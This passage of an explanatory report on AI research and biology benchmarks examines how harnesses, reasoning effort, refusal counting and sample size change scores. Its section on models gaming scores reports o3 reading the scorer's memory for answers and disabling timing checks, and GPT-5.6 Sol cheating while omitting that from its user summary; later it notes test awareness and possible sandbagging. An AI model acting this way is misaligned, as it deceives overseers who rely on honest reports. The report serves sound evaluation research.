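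Whether the experts or the AI agents scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The models quickly found modest improvements but gained less from additional time than the experts did.

A tester can divide the 32 hours into separate runs and keep the best result, and the choice of run length affects the score. Suppose a model usually scores 0.2 in two hours but has a one-in-ten chance of finding an idea that raises its score to 0.9. The best of 16 two-hour runs would average about 0.77. Four eight-hour runs take the same total time, but if the model reliably scored 0.5 in each, the best would also be 0.5.

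### Who has run it

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, leaving out the two that need internet access. It used METR's harness with minimal changes and ran each task 24 times, with two hours per run. To estimate the score for a 32-hour budget, it repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 runs at random and kept the highest score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it used the average score instead, because that task hides the score from the model, which could not have picked its best run.

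Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three tasks. Google shows the scores in a chart and describes the total as "substantially below" its alert threshold, but doesn't give a figure for the threshold in the text. The human results in the chart are from 2024.

METR has run RE-Bench on models from many more companies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a public data page, gives pass rates based on METR's published logs, in which each run counts as a success or a failure.

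| Model | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0% |
| o3 | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4% |

This is the closest thing to a cross-developer ranking on RE-Bench, but it uses pass rates rather than normalised scores. Anthropic reported a normalised score of about 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, although the model passed only 3.4% of its runs in METR's logs. A model can improve on the starting solution many times without reaching the pass mark. Pass rates can also make progress look faster. Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate is nearly five times Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's, but Google found little change on three of its five tasks.

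Opus 4.6 has almost reached the maximum pass rate, so pass-or-fail scoring can no longer measure improvement. The normalised score could still do so because it has no upper limit on the speed tasks.

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on AI research tasks. They did not outperform the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently say how capable they might be with better elicitation. METR now puts more emphasis on a model's time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR measures how long tasks take human experts, fits a curve relating those times to the model's success rate, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. RE-Bench is one of several sources of tasks for this measure, so its results are now often reported as part of a model's time horizon.

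### Models that game the score

On RE-Bench, a model can sometimes raise its score without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, when asked to write fast GPU code, searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. o3 also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the true running time, so its code appeared almost infinitely fast.

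An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's larger set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies around 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task o3 cheated every time. METR suggests that cheating may be more common on RE-Bench because the model can see the entire scoring function. The harder tasks or the different harness could also explain the difference.

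o3 often appeared to know that it was breaking the rules. After o3 planned to cheat in one case, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat on Optimize LLM Foundry made almost no difference. METR knew of only one case of a human participant cheating in a similar way, although participants were paid more for higher scores.

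A single undetected case of cheating can distort the results because the speed tasks have no maximum score. If a model in the example above made its script appear to finish in 0.1 seconds, it would score 5.6. If its best honest result were 0.8, the cheating run would raise its average over all seven tasks by about 0.7. Google's procedure of keeping the best of 16 runs is also sensitive to cheating. If a run can appear more than once in a sample, as is usual in this kind of resampling, one false result among 24 runs would affect about half the samples.

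METR therefore looks for successful cheating and excludes it from the scores it reports. Excluding a run can give a different result from counting it as a failure. Suppose a model cheats in three of ten runs and averages 0.4 in the other seven. Its average is 0.4 if the tester excludes the three runs and 0.28 if they count as zero. A best-of-ten score would be the same either way. If the model cheats in every run, excluding those runs leaves no score, while counting them as zero may greatly understate the model's ability.

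Google made a different choice in its hacking tests for Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved those two properly, so they counted both as successes. Counting them is the more cautious choice when the aim is to detect danger. Google does not mention a similar check for its RE-Bench runs.

Methods for detecting cheating also miss cases. METR compared two methods on a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores found three cases and an AI monitor found four, but the two methods had only two cases in common. Two testers could therefore apply the same rule and still report different scores because one caught more cheating.

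In 2026, METR still found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider the model's time horizon a robust measure of its capabilities. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that made the model more persistent. AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In some cases, Sol took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. In its private reasoning, it often described its strategy as cheating, but it left this out of its summary for the user. Testers who can read the reasoning will probably detect more of this cheating than testers who see only the final work.

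### The developers' own tests

OpenAI has published two better-known alternatives to RE-Bench. The original MLE-bench, from 2024, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. It measures how often an AI agent would have won a medal against the human entrants. In PaperBench, from 2025, a model tries to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, and its work is graded against detailed rubrics. Two government testers, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), included MLAgentBench, a collection of tasks on improving machine-learning models, in their joint evaluation of o1.

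OpenAI's July 2026 suite omits PaperBench and replaces the original MLE-bench with MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems, many of them from 2025 and 2026, and lets the model see its test score up to three times. OpenAI now ranks the model's ordinary solutions against a set of strong solutions instead of comparing them with human entrants' results. It generates the strong solutions with a harness that uses extra computing power. A company that used different reference solutions would get different scores for the same work.

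The rest of the suite consists of four tests:

- The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation contains 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. It also includes six tasks in which a model must discover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments.
- KernelGen 1P asks for fast code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- NanoGPT gives the model one GPU and asks it to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.
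- PostTrainBench Lite gives the model five hours to improve an existing open model on a particular benchmark, such as one for mathematics or programming.

Anthropic's six research tasks cover GPU code, time-series forecasting, text-based reinforcement learning, language-model training, controlling a simulated four-legged robot, and writing a compiler. xAI's three internal suites cover the daily work of its engineers, changes to the software that runs its models, and GPU code.

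| Developer | Date | Scale | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Normalised against a human-written solution | Gemini models, with human results from 2024 |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Different for each test | OpenAI's own |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Speed-ups, errors and pass rates, with thresholds in hours of human work | Anthropic's own |
| xAI | August 2026 | Percentages | xAI's own and competitors' |

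Writing fast GPU code is the one skill that all four companies test, but they measure it in incompatible ways. OpenAI's test needs hardware that outsiders don't have. Anthropic reports the best speed-up on a hard task, which was 449-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 431-fold for Claude Mythos 5. It equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. xAI combines correctness and speed in a single percentage.

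Results that look the same can score differently on each test. In the RE-Bench example, cutting a script's running time from 240 to 60 seconds scores 1. NanoGPT's formula divides the time saved by the original time, which gives 0.75. Anthropic would report a fourfold speed-up, the level it equates with four to eight hours of human work on its training tasks.

The scales also affect how large a gap appears. On the harder version of its language-model training task, Anthropic reports average speed-ups of 14.19 times for Opus 5 and 8.36 times for Mythos 5. NanoGPT's formula would convert these to 0.93 and 0.88, making a large difference in speed look small. OpenAI lists the best human solution to NanoGPT at 72.38%, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. This cannot be compared with Anthropic's results because the two companies start from different training code.

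Only PostTrainBench Lite uses a formula similar to RE-Bench's. A score of 0 means matching the original model, and 1 means matching a version the model's developer trained to follow instructions. However, PostTrainBench Lite caps the score at 1, and an AI judge gives 0 to any run it flags as cheating.

### xAI's comparison with its competitors

xAI is the only one of the four companies whose comparison on these tests includes competitors' models.

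| Model | Engineers' daily work (MTS Eval) | Changes to production software (InferenceEval) | GPU code (KernelBenchInternal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 61.1% | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 43.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1% | 44.1% | 34.4% |

Because xAI ran these tests itself, Grok may have had some advantages. Grok leads on the two suites based on xAI's own engineering work but is nearly 11 points behind Opus 5 on the more general task of writing GPU code. InferenceEval runs in xAI's Grok Build, which may suit Grok better than the other models. InferenceEval also uses xAI's software, so Grok's training data may contain similar code.

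The scores on the engineers' suite come from only 29 tasks, so Grok's lead over Opus 4.8 amounts to about one and a half tasks. xAI also excluded two tasks that Sol refused. Counting them as failures would lower Sol's score from 52.1% to about 48.5%. The tasks are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

InferenceEval addresses one weakness of RE-Bench by making it harder for a model to write code that satisfies only the scorer. xAI hides the checks from the model while it works and gives no credit for code that fails a separate test inside the larger system.

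### From tests to evidence inside the company

Anthropic has moved furthest from comparable tests. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed most of the limits below which Anthropic could rule out dangerous research ability, but concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the threshold at the time. By July, the threshold concerned Anthropic's whole research staff and the overall pace of AI progress. Opus 5 fell short of the top human marks on two tasks, forecasting and the compiler.

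Such tests reward progress on tasks with a clear score, but much of a researcher's job is deciding which problems to work on. A company can also look beyond the tests and observe whether staff can hand over their work and whether research is speeding up, which is what its threshold describes. Anthropic found that AI helped more with engineering work than with research judgement. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on several research tasks, but Anthropic's internal usage data showed no matching jump in adoption.

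Google's thresholds are similar to Anthropic's. One is the ability to replace any team at Google that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost, and the other is a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Google inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's low RE-Bench scores that the model could not yet accelerate research substantially. Anthropic's evidence was instead its daily use of Opus 5 and measures of its research pace, including its capability index.

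Anthropic adapted this index from the public Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and estimates the others with item response theory. It then compares how fast its leading models' scores rose before and after a certain date. For example, if they rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic uses internal benchmark results, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. It also recalculates every score when it adds new models, which slightly changes earlier figures.

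METR has repeatedly examined this kind of evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

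METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's index had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

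The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the drop might have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The choice of models therefore affects even a measure designed to summarise dozens of tests.

In July, Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR's estimate of the overall pace does not directly contradict this, because some of the acceleration may have other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, which is less than a doubling. AI's contribution would reach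 a doubling if the overall pace were 2.25 times the old one, which is well within METR's interval.

Anthropic was also less certain about the acceleration from AI in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

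Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This is a drawback of replacing tests with internal evidence, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up a company's work could help competitors, while a RE-Bench score reveals little about the company's research methods.

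Internal evidence is also hard to compare across companies. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI says an earlier version of the model spent five hours trying to make its own chat service faster. It tested 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which xAI put into use. Together, they made reading prompts 3.1% faster and writing answers 1.5% faster. This is useful research work, but a similar result at Anthropic would depend on how much its engineers had already improved its software.

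An outside evaluator can make results comparable across companies only if it collects the same evidence at each one. After cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon unreliable, METR used other test results and incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. At Anthropic, METR studied the pace of the whole company's progress. The two assessments therefore do not show which company's models contribute more to AI research.

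## How prompts, tools, reasoning effort and refusals move a score

Differences in test conditions could explain several of the gaps between companies' scores described so far. Some testers have measured their effect by running the same model on the same tasks and changing only the prompt, the tools or another setting. Scores changed by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 20.

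Scores also vary between runs under the same conditions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran three models repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified and found that single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*). A two-point effect from a change in conditions is therefore hard to detect without many runs.

### Prompt wording

Rewording a prompt usually has a small effect on current models' scores. Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.84% to 81.4% when Anthropic added an instruction to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. A similar instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about the same amount.

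Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar experiment on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Four popular testing libraries phrase the instructions differently, and only some ask the model to think step by step. Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much across runs with the same setup.

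These experiments varied only the way of asking for an answer. A prompt that changes what counts as an answer, as xAI's version of ProtocolQA may do, could change the score much more.

### Harnesses

The harness has a larger effect, especially on tasks that take many steps. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI concluded that the harness determines performance as much as the model's ability does.

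Models may do best in harnesses built by their own developers. Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line tasks, has its own harness, Terminus 2. The table compares Terminus 2 with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, using results from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and, for GPT-5.2-Codex, from Anthropic.

| Model | Benchmark version | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
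|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 83.4% | 78.2% | 5.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.1 | 83.1% | 80.4% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 2.0 | 64.7% | 57.5% | 7.2 points |

GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 0.3 points when each model uses its developer's harness, but trails by 2.2 points when both use Terminus 2. The leaderboard lists a margin of error of about two points for each score, so either lead could be due to chance.

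The harness made a larger difference in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2, where it scored 65.4%, and compared that with the 64.7% OpenAI's model scored in Codex. This favored OpenAI, since Opus 4.6 would have led by 7.9 points instead of 0.7 if Anthropic had used Terminus 2 scores for both models.

Other experiments found smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither harness was obviously better than METR's default ones for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. A model's solve rate differed by no more than eight percentage points between harnesses, but its token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two harnesses with similar scores could therefore score very differently under a tight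 token limit.

The size of the harness's effect also depends on the task. On SecureBio's knowledge questions, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well with and without Codex. On a task of writing fast GPU code, an experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance compared with Anthropic's standard harness.

A company knows best which harness suits its model, so outside testers are at a disadvantage. OpenAI tried to reduce this disadvantage for GPT-5.6 Sol by giving outside testers, including METR (2026), a guide to setting up Codex.

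### Tools and web access

Tools help some models more than others. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card lists these scores:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4% | 68.9% | 5.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 77.3% | 3.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.5% | 80.4% | 0.9 points |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 5.6 points without tools and by 3.1 with them. Comparing GPT-5.2's score without tools to Opus 4.6's score with tools gives a gap of 2.2 points.

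Web access can also change which skill a test measures. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that models often looked up the published fix for a SWE-bench Pro task instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the record of later code changes, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two models grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points.

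Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55 points of its original score. It lost only 14 points under the restrictions, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The 69.2% listed for Opus 4.8 in the earlier SWE-bench Pro comparison is much closer to Cursor's restricted result than to its unrestricted one.

### Computing infrastructure and time limits

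The computer a model works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different settings for computing resources, while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest setting.

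Part of the reason is that the strict setting caused crashes. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit on memory and processing power, 2.1% when the limit was three times as high and 0.5% with no limit. But tripling the limit hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the success rate rose by almost four points. The extra memory and processing power let the model use methods that were impossible under the limits.

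A memory limit can favour one AI model over another. One task involves fitting a statistical model, and some AI models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. Under a strict limit, the computer runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other AI models avoid the problem by writing the necessary mathematics themselves.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points on such tests unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. The SWE-bench Verified scores of Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 are within 1.3 points of each other, so by that standard they do not establish a ranking.

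Time limits matter too, but the available comparison does not isolate their effect. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3% when the tester allowed about four times as long and used a corrected version of the tasks. The corrections changed 28 tasks, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that they made some previously unsolved tasks solvable. The corrections probably account for some of the seven-point rise.

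A fixed time limit also penalises a model that produces text slowly. Its speed can depend on how busy the company's servers are. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but did not measure this formally.

Testing a model through another company's service can also change its score. Epoch AI found that some services returned cut-off answers or errors, which lowered the scores of models that developers allow others to host. In one case, the requested reasoning effort never reached gpt-oss, so it performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and a standard one.

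One remedy is to retest older models whenever the setup changes. Epoch AI did this for key models in February 2026, after it upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness, environments and token limits and saw scores rise significantly. Its chart now shows only results from the new setup by default.

### Reasoning effort

Changing a model's reasoning effort can move its score by ten points or by almost nothing. In each of the following comparisons, a competitor's score lies between one model's scores at two effort levels, so which model is ahead depends on the effort level used.

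| Test | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.1% (low) | 65.4% (max) | GPT-5.2-Codex, 57.5% |
| MCP-Atlas, a test of using outside tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% (high) | 59.5% (max) | GPT-5.2, 60.6% |
| EEBench, a test of circuit design | Grok 4.6 | 53.0% (high) | 60.0% (extra high) | Claude Fable 5, 54.2% |

At medium effort, Opus 4.6 scored 61.1% on Terminal-Bench, enough to put it ahead, and used 23% fewer output tokens than at maximum effort. More reasoning can also lower a score. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 did worse at maximum effort than at a lower setting. Anthropic put the maximum-effort result in its main table, where Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.2, and gave the higher score in a footnote.

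The effect of reasoning effort varies between benchmarks, even for one model. xAI reports that moving from high to extra-high effort raised Grok 4.6's score by seven points on EEBench, but by only about one point on the coding tests CursorBench and DeepSWE. Readers therefore cannot correct for a difference in effort by adding a fixed number of points.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 addresses this by plotting scores as curves across levels of effort. Its biology section also explains how OpenAI estimated the cost and waiting time for each result. Cost matters because the same effort setting can mean very different amounts of computation in a large model and a small one. In this invented example, the order of the two models depends on whether a reader compares them at the same setting or at the same cost:

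| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 42%, at $2 per task | 50%, at $8 per task |
| Small model | 34%, at $0.50 per task | 45%, at $2 per task |

The large model leads by eight points at low effort and five at high effort. But at $2 per task, the small model scores 45% and the large one 42%. The best point for comparison depends on the user. An attacker with plenty of money would choose the large model at high effort, while one who wanted to try thousands of targets cheaply might prefer the small model.

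OpenAI plots ExploitGym success against output tokens and describes GPT-5.6 Luna as similar to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra as similar to GPT-5.5, and Sol as ahead of them all. Sol's lead therefore doesn't come only from writing more, but the order within each similar pair could change with the token count. More reasoning effort did not always help on PostTrainBench Lite, where models sometimes did worse because they focused too narrowly on the test.

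The curves contain more information than a single score, but for many tests the card's text gives only the best result. Sol's 55.5% on the virology questions, for example, is the top of its curve. Anyone who quotes that figure beside another company's single score leaves out the rest of the curve.

Reasoning effort can also differ between sections of the same card. For its August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because those settings account for the vast majority of use. It runs capability tests at maximum effort. A model's refusal rate and its biology score may therefore come from quite different settings.

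### Three ways to count a refusal

When a model refuses a question, the tester learns little about whether the model could have answered correctly. Counting the refusal as wrong makes the model look less capable. Dropping the question avoids this, but the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit on the score the model would have got without refusing.

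Suppose a test has 50 routine questions and 50 harder ones about dangerous viruses. Models A and B are equally capable, and each would get 40 of the routine questions and 20 of the harder ones right if it answered them all. Model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Model B refuses 40 of the harder questions and gets four of the other ten right, so it gets 44 right out of the 60 it answers.

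| How refusals count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 60% | 44% |
| Dropped | 60% | 73.3% |
| As correct | 60% | 84% |

None of the three methods gives Model B's true score of 60%. Dropping refusals makes Model B look better than Model A because Model B refused mostly hard questions.

How refusals are counted can decide whether a model crosses a warning threshold. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge in biology, where the threshold is 80%, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with them counted as correct. The two scores imply that GPT-5.4 refused or only partly answered 18.8% of the questions, and dropping those would give a score of almost exactly 80%. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plotted the unadjusted 65% for GPT-5.4 and warned readers that this made the older model look weak.

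SecureBio found a more extreme case in April 2026, when it compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4 on its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The GPT-5.5 version refused nothing and scored 56.2%. Opus 4 refused over half the questions but scored higher on those it answered. If refusals were counted as wrong, Opus 4 would rank behind the GPT-5.5 version, because it would score below 50% even if all its answers were correct.

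On a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, and its score on the rest was again higher than GPT-5.5's. A score based on less than a tenth of a test is weak evidence of how a model would do on the whole test. SecureBio marks such results in its charts with faded points and a warning sign. It could make a fairer comparison by using its saved results to score GPT-5.5 on only the questions that Opus 4 answered.

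Differences in refusal rates can also change a ranking. On World-Class Bio, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% after SecureBio excluded the roughly 16% of questions the model refused, while the GPT-5.5 version scored 53.2%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would score about 48%. The GPT-5.5 version refused only 4.9% of the questions, so it would score at least 50.6% and rank higher.

There were also too few refusals to explain on their own the 59.7% that OpenAI later cited for GPT-5.5 on the same test. Even if every refusal in April had counted as correct, the score would have reached only 58.1%.

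SecureBio found that refusals often contain answers, although all three methods treat them as if they don't. On a task of designing DNA fragments that evade safety screening, the GPT-5.5 version fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On one protein-design task, it stated a refusal in every run but often went on to describe a "safer" alternative that met many of the original criteria. Dropping those runs would leave no score, and counting them as zero would hide that some contained information a malicious user could have used.

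### Which version of the model

Developers can avoid most of these problems by testing a version that doesn't refuse. To do this, they need to switch off the company's filters, which run outside the model and can block a question or an answer. They also need to remove the refusals the model learned in training, which remain when the filters are off.

The three companies remove different layers:

- Anthropic tests helpful-only snapshots alongside ordinary ones and uses the highest score, as it did for Opus 5. With Opus 4.6, some snapshots did better in biology and others in cyber or autonomy tests.
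- xAI runs its biology and cyber capability tests without production safeguards. It generally tests the final deployed checkpoint, so Grok may keep some trained refusals. xAI gives no refusal rate for its VCT result.
- OpenAI gave SecureBio two kinds of GPT-5.6 Sol, both without biological filters. One was the planned release version, which still had its trained refusals. The other was a "railfree" version, OpenAI's term for a helpful-only model.

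The release and railfree versions of Sol performed similarly on one of SecureBio's tests and very differently on another. When Sol had to rebuild published biology software from scientific papers, the release version recovered 82% of the original performance and the railfree version 85%. On the DNA-screening task, SecureBio reports that the railfree version set a record while the release version refused, so a company that tested only the release version would have found no ability on that task.

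Removing refusals does not always produce the highest score. GPT-6 Astra's standard version beat its helpful-only version at predicting the effects of mutations. Further training can change other abilities, and chance also affects scores, so testing both versions is safer than assuming the helpful-only one is stronger. Comparisons between companies should use the same kind of version for each. A reader who wants to know what the public can do with a model needs the score of the released version with its filters on.

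A model might also do worse on purpose, or behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did. It suggests treating affected tests much like contaminated ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may recognise fewer tests or just mention them less. When Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer incorrectly, Sol's accuracy did not fall. The published evidence therefore gives no sign that Sol lowered its capability scores by underperforming deliberately, but it does not rule this out for other tests or other companies' models.

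## Small samples and missing error bars

Two scores can differ by chance even when the test conditions are identical. A test may happen to cover topics that a model handles well, or randomness in the model's answers may raise its score in one run. The standard error estimates the typical size of these effects. System cards seldom report it for shared benchmarks, but readers can estimate it roughly from the score and the number of questions.

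### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. Its score on that question is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

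SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 52% on the VCT's 322 questions has a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48/322), or 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 46.5% to 57.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

For the gap between two independent scores, the variances add up:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When two models both score near 52% on the VCT, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 3.9 points. If the models are equally capable, the gap will exceed 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time. A system card that compares two equally capable models on 20 tests would therefore show one gap that large on average.

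### Choice of questions and variation between runs

Chance enters a score through the choice of questions and through the randomness of the model's answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If x is the model's long-run success rate on a given question and K is the number of runs, then for right-or-wrong questions:

SE² = (variance of x across questions + average of x(1 − x)/K) / n

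Running each question more times reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, the model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. On a test of 322 questions, this would give a standard error of 2.8 points after one run and 1.8 after ten. More runs could not bring it below 1.6, because the model might still have done better or worse on other questions.

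Miller also warns against lowering the randomness of a model's output just to get steadier scores. The model might then always get right a question it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to answer correctly 40% of the time. Repeated runs would agree with each other, but scores would vary more from question to question. In Miller's example, that variance triples.

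### What SecureBio's ± 0.3% covers

SecureBio reports that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the VCT over at least ten runs, but does not define the ±. The basic formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points, about nine times as large. Treating ten runs as 3,220 independent answers would be a mistake, because the runs repeat the same questions, but even that gives a standard error of 0.9 points. The ± therefore appears to cover only the variation between runs.

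On World-Class Bio, which has 96 questions, SecureBio gives ± 0.8% for GPT-5.2 and ± 3.8% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Both models refused about 16% of the questions, so they answered similar numbers. The ± must therefore depend on something other than the number of questions answered, such as how consistent each model was or how many times SecureBio ran it.

The 0.3% could be the standard deviation of the runs, which would mean the score typically moved by only one question out of 322 from run to run. It could also be the standard error of the average of ten runs, in which case the score typically moved by about three questions, which seems more plausible. Either way, the model must have got most questions right every time or wrong every time. The choice of questions then contributes an error of between 2.6 and 2.8 points, close to the maximum possible.

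The small ± helps check whether a model's score on these 322 questions is stable, but it does not show how precisely the test measures skill at virology troubleshooting.

### Which published gaps exceed chance

The table applies the basic formulas to several published gaps. The calculations assume that each score comes from one run, that the two scores being compared are independent, and that the VCT has 322 questions and open-ended ProtocolQA has 108.

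| Test | Models and scores | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Claude Opus 5, 59%; Claude Mythos 5, 56% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| VCT | Claude Opus 5, 59%; Claude Opus 4.8, 47% | 12.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| VCT | Grok 4.6, 67.4%; Grok 4.5, 65.5% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| VCT | Grok 4.6, 67.4%; Claude Opus 5, 59% | 8.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
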